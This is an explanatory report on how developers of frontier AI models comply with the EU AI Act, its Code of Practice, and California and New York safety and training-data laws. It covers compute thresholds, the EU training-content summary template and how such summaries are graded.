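# Complying with frontier AI safety rules: training-content disclosure, proof that mitigations work, and changing standards

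## Which developers and models the rules cover

Frontier AI safety rules are laws for developers of the most capable AI models. They require a developer to document how it handles severe risks, publish much of that documentation, and report serious incidents to a public authority. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The AI Act and another California law, AB 2013, also require developers to describe their training data. These duties apply without proof that a model has caused harm. Whether a company is covered depends mostly on how much computation went into its model, where it offers the model and, in the American states, its revenue.

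### From company policy to law

These laws centre on safety frameworks, in which developers set out which severe risks they assess, what level of risk they accept and what they will do when a model reaches that level. Frameworks usually define risk tiers, which are levels of risk or capability that trigger stated mitigations. A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring how people use it, or protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. The frameworks began as company policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit that same month, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before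 the Paris summit in February 2025, though no one could fine them for breaking the promise.

Legislators then adopted the framework format and attached penalties to it. The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* opens with the legislature's reasons for acting: the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them gave information consistent and sufficient enough to protect the public. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference for laboratory staff, points out that SB 53 makes a developer's commitments in its own framework legally binding. The developer still writes most of those commitments itself, so a company that fears penalties has some reason to make fewer commitments or keep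 them vague.

The duty to disclose training content comes from transparency and copyright law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that developers train on vast amounts of text, images and video, some of it under copyright, so the AI Act requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. AB 2013 also regulates data and does not address catastrophic risk. A developer with an excellent safety programme could therefore still violate either law's data requirements.

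In practice, the same companies have both kinds of duty, and in the EU they answer to the same regulator, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of these models. By 1 September 2026, the Commission had sent more than thirty companies requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported two main subjects, the safety and security of models and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, later said that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about twenty had received questions on copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

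### The laws side by side

Article 53 of the AI Act covers every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models. The duties in both articles fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

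The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to meet the Act's duties, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. A developer that has signed the Code, or a chapter of it, is called a Signatory.

| Rule | Who must comply | Since when | Core duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
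| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; copyright policy; public training-content summary | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models | Same dates | Model evaluation; risk assessment and mitigation; serious-incident reports; cybersecurity | Same |
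| Code of Practice | Signatories, for the chapters they signed | August 2025 | Ways to meet Article 53; for systemic-risk models also a safety framework, a Model Report to the AI Office on each model, and tests by external evaluators | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only where annual revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Public safety framework; public report with each new model; summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports; whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation |
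| AB 2013 (California) | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians, with no compute or revenue threshold | 1 January 2026, for systems released since 2022 | Public documentation of training datasets | None stated in the statute |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended in March 2026 | Same thresholds as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | From 1 January 2027 | Close to SB 53, with a more detailed framework, faster incident reports and a disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

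The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some published guides give a different date. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, for example, gives 1 July 2027. The amending bill set the January date, replacing a clause that would have started the law ninety days after enactment. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. Hochul had objected that the first version lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendment replaced the whole article with one close to California's. Older descriptions of the Act can therefore be wrong about its contents as well as its date. The JD Supra article also lists an audit duty that the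 amended text does not contain.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. According to METR, an AI evaluation organisation, it has the same thresholds as California's law, takes effect on the same day as the RAISE Act, and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

The state laws and the Code cover slightly different dangers. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or destroy more than $1 billion worth of property, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control. The Code covers loss of control, cyber offence and the same kinds of weapons, and adds harmful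 manipulation.

The penalties differ far more. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could face an EU fine of up to €300 million, compared with single-digit millions of dollars for a violation in New York. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3% of turnover is more than €15 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission also gained the power to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market. In SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the main penalty clause names only large frontier developers, which are companies that have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company with a model of that size but less revenue must still publish basic facts about each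 model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Training compute

All of these laws except AB 2013 classify models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A developer can estimate compute before training a model, but cannot reliably predict the model's abilities that early. Compute also grows with both model size and the amount of training data, so one compute threshold can replace separate thresholds for each. The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

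The Commission's guidelines set the lowest threshold. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much compute. The threshold is indicative, and a model above it is not covered if its function is too narrow, such as only transcribing speech or only playing chess. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack.

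The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The American states' rules start at 10^26.

For a standard large language model, the Commission accepts a well-known approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The factor of six comes from the way training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training program works out how to correct the error. Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

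6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

The result is more than twice the EU threshold and about a quarter of the American one. The EU therefore requires a full risk assessment from this developer, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply to it, whatever its revenue. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the EU threshold at about 8 trillion training tokens and the American one at about 83 trillion.

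The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Developers of other designs have to either count the operations per training step or multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. The two methods should roughly agree. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the example model would take about 13.5 million chip-hours, or eight weeks on 10,000 chips.

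Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models. If it uses distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, it may also leave out the compute that trained the larger model. A distilled model can therefore have much of the larger model's ability but only a small fraction of its counted compute. The RAISE Act counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

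### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long before a large training run, so the guidelines expect them to estimate a model's compute before training begins. The developer in the example would probably have to notify the Commission before training its model. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. An error of up to 30% is acceptable, so the true figure in the example could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.1 × 10^25, all of which is above the threshold. With the same margin, a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 could be over the threshold, and the guidelines tell it to keep monitoring its compute during and after training. Further training after release can also push an older model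 over the threshold.

A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, normally by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the useful evidence is benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. Good safeguards do not help the provider's case because, in the Commission's view, a model with strong mitigations still poses the risks that those mitigations address. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it tells the provider, and the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

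The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons.

The Act can cover a model that is never put on the public market. Under the guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models kept in-house are out of scope. Coverage also doesn't depend on a company's home country. Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission sent its questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and companies in China.

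The EU AI Act also covers models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, but their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives that date after the July 2026 amendments to the Act.

### Modified models and open models

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains another developer's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the change is significant. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, a third is 8 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, or 0.5% of the original compute. The company would need to train on nearly 7 trillion tokens to exceed a third. If it cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which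 is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

The duties of a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model depend on the original model. If the original was not a systemic-risk model, the company documents only its own modification and summarises only the data it added. If it was, the new model also counts as a systemic-risk model, and the company must meet all the obligations in Article 55. The Commission says that few modifications meet the test today and that it wrote the rule with future ones in mind. The RAISE Act has no one-third rule, but its definition of a frontier developer similarly excludes small modifiers because it covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute.

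The EU partly exempts open models from its rules. Their providers need not draw up the technical documentation, prepare information for companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, license the model so that anyone can use, change and redistribute it, and not charge for access. A licence does not qualify if it bars commercial use or requires services with very many users to sign a separate agreement. Providers of fully open models still need a copyright policy and a training-content summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

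The EU exemption for open models does not cover models with systemic risk. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an Austrian regulator's estimate that training Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Like the example model, it is above the EU threshold and below the American one. The RAISE Act makes no exception for open models, but it exempts New York's colleges and universities for academic research, and a state-backed research consortium.

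### What signing the Code changes

About 26 companies had signed the Code by the time the duties began in August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, arguing that the Code would hold back innovation and that European AI policy had taken a wrong turn (Newswav). It had still not signed in late July 2026, days before fines became possible, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

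A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act, and has to show by other means that its measures are adequate, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. For Signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they keep to the Code, and may count that in their favour when setting a fine. Meta has to prove compliance without the Code for all its duties. xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright, but can use the Code's easier route for safety. Providers may still sign at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

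Signatories do not get legal certainty, because only a harmonised standard, a European technical standard made at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption of compliance. The guidelines show how the Commission interprets the law and will enforce it, but they do not bind providers. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

### How many companies the EU line catches

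In a statement in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *AI Act Documents*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code say they wrote the Safety and Security chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, and that they repeatedly told the AI Office so. They based this on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They warned that a fixed compute threshold does not match that definition. The most advanced models keep improving while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, and each year more developers can afford a training run of that size. A chapter designed for a handful of very rich companies would then apply to many that are neither at the frontier nor rich.

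By April 2026, tens of models were probably within months of passing the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), which called the threshold outdated. Experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had not committed to one, but a review of the threshold was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

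Virkkunen's figure of about ten companies for the safety questions is within the chairs' range, but it is weak evidence that the assumption has held. She was describing the companies the Commission chose to question, and the law may cover others. Models also outnumber companies, because one developer can have several above the threshold. If a company's model has just crossed the 10^25 threshold but is well behind the leaders, its remedy for now is to contest the presumption. The guidelines help, since they treat "most advanced" as a moving standard and take into account how far a model exceeds the threshold. But the company has to make the case itself and meet all the duties until the Commission agrees.

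## Compiling the summary of training content

The AI Act requires the public summary of training content to be "sufficiently detailed" and leaves the details to a mandatory template, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025. A provider must post the completed summary on its website and everywhere it distributes the model by the day the model reaches the EU market. Some providers did not, and the AI Office sent its August 2026 questions on copyright and training data to companies in this group, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

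The summary covers all data used in training, whether or not anyone holds rights in it. This includes every stage, from pre-training on huge collections of text and images to the fine-tuning that shapes how the model answers. The summary does not cover documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them.

The Commission wanted the summary to help copyright holders enforce their rights, and to be useful to researchers, companies that build on the models, and people whose personal data developers use. It also had to protect trade secrets, so it compromised by requiring different amounts of detail for different kinds of source. What a developer must disclose about an article therefore depends heavily on how the developer obtained it.

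### The model and the size of its data

The form begins with the provider's name and contact details, its EU representative if it has one, the exact version names of the models covered, any general-purpose model they derive from, and the date they went on the EU market. The developer then ticks a size band for each kind of data:

| Kind of data | Smallest band | Middle band | Largest band |
|---|---|---|---|
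| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

These bands are very wide. The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000, and the previous section's example model, with 20 trillion training tokens, would be in the same top band as a model trained on ten times as much. The Commission chose broad ranges so that developers would not have to reveal their exact mix of data. Developers measure size after filtering and other pre-processing, and may leave out datasets that keep changing.

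For each kind of data, the developer also lists the general types of content, such as press articles, source code or podcasts. It gives the month of its most recent data, says whether training continues on newer data, and describes the languages covered, especially the EU's official ones. It includes regional or demographic characteristics only if the information is relevant and readily available.

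### Which sources a developer must name

Public datasets are collections that a third party compiled and anyone can download for free. The developer must name and link to each "large" one. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of any one kind used in training. For example, if a developer uses 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, it must name every dataset that contributed more than 300 billion. It may not split a dataset to get below 3%. For smaller datasets, a general description of the content is enough.

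The 3% rule keeps the list short, since at most 33 datasets can each exceed 3% of the same total. It also favours developers who combine many small sources. A developer who used a hundred text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them.

The Commission requires much less detail about private data. If a developer has bought licences from rightsholders or their representatives, it ticks "yes" and states which kinds of data the licences cover. It need not name the licensors, because the Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about the agreements they signed. For other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, the developer names the main ones that are already publicly known and describes the rest.

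The most demanding fields concern data that the developer crawled from the web itself or paid someone to crawl. It must give:

- the name and purpose of each crawler;
- how the crawlers behave, for example at paywalls and password-protected sites;
- the months in which they collected data;
- a comprehensive description of the content and the types of website;
- a list of the most relevant domains, such as "example.com".

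A large firm must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it scraped from each. A small or medium-sized firm, including a start-up, must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large firm that trains on pages from 3 million domains would therefore list 300,000 of them. A small firm using the same pages would list only 1,000, because 5% would be 150,000. The 1,000 limit applies to any small or medium-sized firm that used more than 20,000 domains. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) repeated these percentages.

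Even the large firm's list leaves out 2.7 million domains, and an illustrator's personal website is likely to be among them. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

If a developer ranked domains by file size alone, video sites would take up most of the list, so the Commission asks for a list that represents all the kinds of data. It does not specify whether to measure each domain's content before or after filtering. A site with a million near-identical pages could rank high before filtering and low after it.

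Developers can also avoid the domain list by using someone else's crawl. Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that takes its web text from there names the archive if it is above the 3% threshold and lists no domains. If it had crawled the same pages itself, it might have had to list hundreds of thousands of domains.

For user data, the developer answers two yes-or-no questions: whether it trained on people's interactions with the model, and whether it trained on data from its other products, such as email or social media. If either answer is yes, it describes the products and the kinds of data. Data that customers supply to fine-tune a model for their own purposes does not count as user data.

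Synthetic data is material that an AI model generated. Existing data that a model only cleaned or captioned does not count. If a general-purpose model on the market generated the data, the developer names that model and links to its summary. If the developer used other models, including its own unreleased ones, it must provide information about them, with a general description of their training data where the developer knows what the data was and rightsholders may need the description. Without this rule, a developer could train an internal model on data it did not want to disclose, then train its public model on the internal model's output and report only that output.

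A last field covers everything else, such as scanned books, and examples or ratings that a developer paid people to write.

### Opt-outs and crawlers

In the final part of the template, the developer describes how it processed its data. It explains in general terms how it removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. Its methods might include blocklists, keywords or classifiers, which are models that sort documents into categories. It also states whether it has signed the Code and how it respected opt-outs from data mining, both in its own crawls and in datasets from others.

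The opt-outs come from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. For online works, rightsholders can do this in a machine-readable form. A developer needs permission to mine a reserved work.

The Court of Justice may soon interpret this exception in a case between the press publisher Like Company and Google. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court in November that training a language model on protected works involves copying them. But he considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. The Court could therefore decide the case without answering them.

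The AI Act requires every provider to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs. To implement this, Measure 1.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Copyright Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to using crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Signatories must also respect other machine-readable opt-outs if a European or international standards body has adopted them. An opt-out protocol that no standards body has adopted can also qualify if it is technically workable, rightsholders use it widely, and developers and rightsholders have generally agreed on it in EU-level talks.

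Under the same measure, Signatories publish information about their crawlers and how they handle robots.txt and other opt-outs. They must also offer rightsholders automatic notice of changes, for instance through a web feed. This matters because a site owner who wants to block AI crawlers but still appear in search engines has to block each AI crawler by name, and a new crawler can get through until the owner learns its name. The AI Office discussed these duties with Signatories in July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

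The chapter also prohibits Signatories from bypassing paywalls and requires them to keep their crawlers off websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. Signatories must give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain. The chapter encourages those that run search engines to ensure that opting out of AI training does not hurt a site's place in search results.

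There is still disagreement about which opt-out protocols should supplement robots.txt. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes a fragmented field that includes the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which rightsholders designed for the EU exception, and C2PA, a broader system for labelling media. According to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, from the picture agency association CEPIC, the Commission consulted on seven protocols and met strong disagreement. The Commission held a first workshop in June 2026 and then postponed the second.

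Robots.txt covers a website, so it does not help a photographer whose picture appears on somebody else's site. A label inside the image file could travel with the picture, but de Champris (2026) objects in *Copyright & AI* that anyone can alter such labels, that websites routinely strip them, and that they cannot reliably show who owns a work. He was writing for a technology industry group whose members would have to pay for compliance, but his point about stripping holds regardless, because a crawler cannot follow a label that a website has removed. The Commission is finishing a study of a possible alternative, a registry that would identify works by digital fingerprints of their content.

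Following robots.txt does not guarantee compliance with copyright law. The Code leaves rightsholders free to opt out in any appropriate way, and Signatories remain responsible for complying with the law. The Code also does not change how copyright law applies to data scraped by others. A developer that takes its web text from Common Crawl can leave out the domain list but still has to deal with the opt-outs.

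### The records behind the form

Many answers on the form are a single tick or a short description, but a developer needs detailed records to get them right. The template's fields imply at least the following:

| Record | What it should contain | What it is needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inventory | Name, version, link, licence, download date, and size after filtering for each kind of data | Size bands; the 3% test |
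| Crawl log | Crawler, date, address and amount of content for each page, with the robots.txt file as it stood that day | Crawler fields; domain list; opt-outs |
| Licences and contracts | Supplier, permitted uses, kinds of data | Private-data fields |
| Processing history | Each filtering and deduplication step, and what it removed | Sizes; removal of illegal content |
| Synthetic-data log | Generating model and version, purpose, source material | Synthetic-data fields |

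These records are difficult to reconstruct after training. Developers usually break documents into tokens and shuffle them, and the resulting files may not show where a passage came from. A developer that did not keep each document's web address would have to match its training text against the original crawl, if it still has that crawl, to produce a list of domains.

Deduplication, which removes repeated text, can change which datasets a developer has to name. Suppose the developer's public text totals 10 trillion tokens after deduplication, which puts the 3% threshold at 300 billion. One public dataset started with 310 billion tokens, 20 billion of which also appear in a second public dataset. If the developer deletes the first dataset's copies, that dataset falls to 290 billion tokens and the developer no longer has to name it. If the developer deletes the second dataset's copies instead,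 the first stays at 310 billion and the developer must name it. A developer that did not record which copies it kept cannot apply the 3% test reliably.

Websites change too, so today's robots.txt file does not show what the owner allowed on the day of the crawl. Synthetic text may contain nothing that identifies the model that generated it, and the developer may have since retired that model.

Developers could soon need good records for more than the template. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the Commission consulted on possible changes to copyright law, including record-keeping duties and independent audits for AI developers. Another option was to presume that a developer used a rightsholder's content unless it can show otherwise, so a developer would need records of what it left out as well as what it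 used. The Commission had not committed to any of these options.

### Modified, updated and older models

A company that becomes a provider by modifying another developer's model must name the original model in its summary. A developer releasing several versions of its own model can use one summary for all of them if their summaries would be identical. Otherwise, the summary for each later version covers only the extra data and links to the summary for the original version.

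In distillation, the larger model's output is training data for the smaller one. The developer therefore has to report the larger model in the synthetic-data fields, even though its compute may not be counted.

A developer that keeps training a model on new data after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the summary significantly.

Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 may leave gaps if they cannot find the information despite their best efforts, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must state and justify each gap. The template gives no such allowance for newer models. The older models' summaries are not due until August 2027, so before then a reader who follows the links from a recent model to an older one may find no summary.

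### A completed summary: Apertus

Apertus is a family of open language models from Switzerland. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers version 1.5, which went on the EU market on 14 July 2026. This single document covers four models: an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model, each with and without training to follow instructions. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gave top marks to the summary for an earlier version.

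The Institute ticked the top band for text and volunteered the actual figure, 17 trillion tokens. It named eighteen large public datasets, six each for text, audio and images, and gave a description and licence for each, although the template does not require licences. One of them is FineWeb-2, a filtered collection of Common Crawl pages in many languages. The Institute reported no licensed data, other private data or user data. It also linked to a full list of pre-training datasets and to code for preparing the data, so outsiders can check much of the summary. A developer that treats its data mix as a trade secret is unlikely to disclose this much.

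The section on opt-outs is unusually specific. The Institute identified the websites that were blocking common AI crawlers in January 2025, then removed their pages from its datasets, including pages collected as far back as 2013. The summary also shows the method's limits. The Institute reused the same list for version 1.5, whose data runs to April 2026, so the list would miss a site that began blocking AI crawlers after January 2025. When it filtered image datasets, it removed images only from sites on the list and did not check other sites.

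Other fields are incomplete. The Institute answered "yes" to using crawlers but gave no crawler names, collection dates or domain list. It may have meant the crawls behind its public datasets, which belong in another part of the form. It also answered "yes" to using synthetic data without naming the models that generated it. Under illegal content, it described a classifier that removes toxic text. For images, it mentioned only removing duplicates and converting formats, neither of which would remove illegal images.

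### The confidential form and California's law

Signatories to the Code's transparency chapter also complete the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which covers the model's design, training, energy use and data. The AI Office can request the parts it needs, for itself or for national authorities, and must keep them confidential. Companies that build on the model receive a smaller set of answers without having to ask.

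California's AB 2013 also requires public documentation, but the required contents differ from those of the EU summary. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve items that the documentation must include at a minimum.

| | EU public summary | Model Documentation Form | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Everyone | AI Office and national authorities on request; companies building on the model see some answers | Everyone |
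| Amount of data | Three broad bands for each kind | Two significant figures for the AI Office, one for national authorities | Number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers |
| Sources | Large public datasets and publicly known private ones, by name | Categories of source and methods of obtaining data | Sources or owners of datasets, with no size threshold |
| Crawled websites | Top 10% of domains, fewer for small firms | No list | No list |
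| Copyright | How the developer respected opt-outs | How it obtained rights to third-party data, if the summary does not show this | Whether the data includes protected material; whether the developer bought or licensed it |
| Personal data | Whether it trained on users' data | How it looked for personal data that would be unlawful to process | Whether the data includes personal information |

The Form therefore fills some of the gaps in the public summary. The public would learn only that the example model used more than 10 trillion tokens, but the AI Office could obtain the figure of 20 trillion. For licensed data, the summary shows little more than a ticked box, while the Form requires the developer to explain how it obtained the rights. The Form also covers the data used to test the model, any methods for detecting bias, and how the developer selected its data. Unlike a rightsholder,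 the AI Office can compare the two documents to find conflicts.

AB 2013 requires some facts that the EU template does not, such as when the developer first used each dataset and how the datasets serve the system's purpose. It is vaguer about the level of detail, because it requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets, including their sources or owners, but has no equivalent of the 3% or 10% rules. A company could read it as requiring either a list of every dataset or only a paragraph about broad categories. xAI has challenged the law in court, and an appeal court heard the case in November 2026 but had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

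California's law also covers more companies that modify models than EU law does. Fine-tuning a large model with 0.5% of its original compute, as in the earlier example, does not make a company a provider in the EU. In California, the company must publish documentation under AB 2013 if the fine-tuning materially changes what the system can do or how well it performs, and the company offers the system to the public there. It must do so again before each later release that makes a material change. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

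A developer subject to all these rules can work from one set of records if those records meet the most detailed requirement for each item. The records would need to include token counts precise enough for the AI Office, the amount of content from each crawled domain, and, for California, the date the developer first used each dataset.

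## Judging whether a training-content summary says enough

A developer can fill in every field of the Commission's template and still tell rightsholders almost nothing they can act on. The Commission has not explained how to judge whether a summary is detailed enough, so Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz devised their own test in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which publishes the grades in an online tracker. Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the research. All three have urged the AI Office to act against developers that ignore the disclosure rule, so they are not neutral, but they publish their questions and weights so that anyone can recalculate the grades.

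### How the scoring works

Each summary gets two grades. Transparency measures whether the developer gave the required information clearly, completely, consistently and correctly. Usefulness measures whether people can find the summary, understand it and use it, for example to block a crawler or make a copyright claim.

The grades are based on 242 questions about the summary. For each question, an evaluator gives 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, then multiplies by a weight between 1 and 25, listed in the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*. A question about the format of a date has a weight of 1. The questions with a weight of 25 are about whether the developer provides a list of crawled domains and whether that list is accurate, accessible and readable. The evaluators add up the points and divide by the most that the summary could have earned,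 leaving out questions that do not apply. A score of 95% earns an A+, 60% a C+ and 40% a D+, while anything under 25% is an F.

The domain list counts heavily toward a summary's usefulness score. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) gave one of OpenAI's summaries 153.5 of the 323 applicable usefulness points, or 48%, a D+. An accessible and readable list of domains would have added 50 points and raised the score to 63%, a C+.

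The method evaluates only the document, so it cannot establish whether the answers are true. The evaluators assume that information is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. A developer that invented a plausible list of domains would therefore get full marks for it until someone discovered the fabrication.

The score can also depend on a single yes-or-no answer. In the Apertus 1.5 summary, described in the previous section, the developers ticked "yes" for the question on crawlers but left the fields below it blank. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the summary 61% for usefulness. If the developers had ticked "no", the crawler questions would have dropped out of the scoring and the same document would have scored 97%. The tracker has since raised the summary's grade.

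A middling grade also does not prove that a developer broke the law. The evaluators count optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers who volunteer more, so a developer that supplies only the legal minimum loses points. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators chose the weights by their own judgement and had not yet tested them with rightsholders or regulators. In the first round, one evaluator scored each summary and a second checked the work. They recorded no disagreements, but two people scoring separately would have been a stricter test.

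### From five summaries to eighty

In January 2026, the researchers searched the web, model pages, legal pages and technical reports for summaries. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and could grade only five documents. Apertus got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and Bria AI, Hugging Face and the Polish project SpeakLeash got grades between A and C+. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got a D and an F. It resembled the template but had a different title, so Microsoft may not have intended it as the legal summary. Where the template has a question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

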